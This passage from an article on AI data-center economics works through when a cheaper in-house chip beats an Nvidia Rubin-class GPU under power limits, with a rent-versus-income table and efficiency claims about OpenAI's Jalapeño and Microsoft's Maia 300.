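Matsuoka's figures show when that argument holds. Suppose a data center has power for one more chip. It can buy a Rubin-class GPU for $68,000 or use its own chip, which costs $41,000, draws as much power and does 80% of the work. The owner saves $27,000, or 77 cents an hour over four years, but gives up a fifth of what the GPU would have earned:

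| Rent for the GPU's work, per hour | Income given up | Gain or loss from using the cheaper chip |
|---|---|---|
| $3.35 (the GPU's full cost) | $0.67 | +$0.10 |
| $3.85 | $0.77 | $0 |
| $10.00 | $2.00 | −$1.23 |

These figures leave out interest and the design cost. When computing rents for about what it costs to provide, the cheaper chip is slightly better. At $10 an hour, the lower end of what SpaceX's largest tenants paid for Blackwell chips in November, the GPU is clearly better even though its price includes Nvidia's margin. A saving on the chip is worth less as power becomes scarcer.

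OpenAI accepts Nvidia's premise. Shan and colleagues say that power limits the company more than money or floor space, and that OpenAI designed Jalapeño to produce as many tokens per megawatt as possible. In their comparison, Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt than the best public results for Vera Rubin, even without speculative decoding. Microsoft makes a similar claim with its 40% figure for Maia 300. At a rent of $10 an hour, a chip that did 40% more work with the same power would earn an extra $4 an hour, about five times what its owner saves by avoiding the vendor's price.

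The argument therefore favors whichever chip is most efficient, which may not be Nvidia's. It also weakens if rents keep falling or if data centers find other sources of power. Some operators already install gas turbines on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. They can get more power at a high price, so an inefficient chip means spending more on turbines and fuel rather than losing sales.
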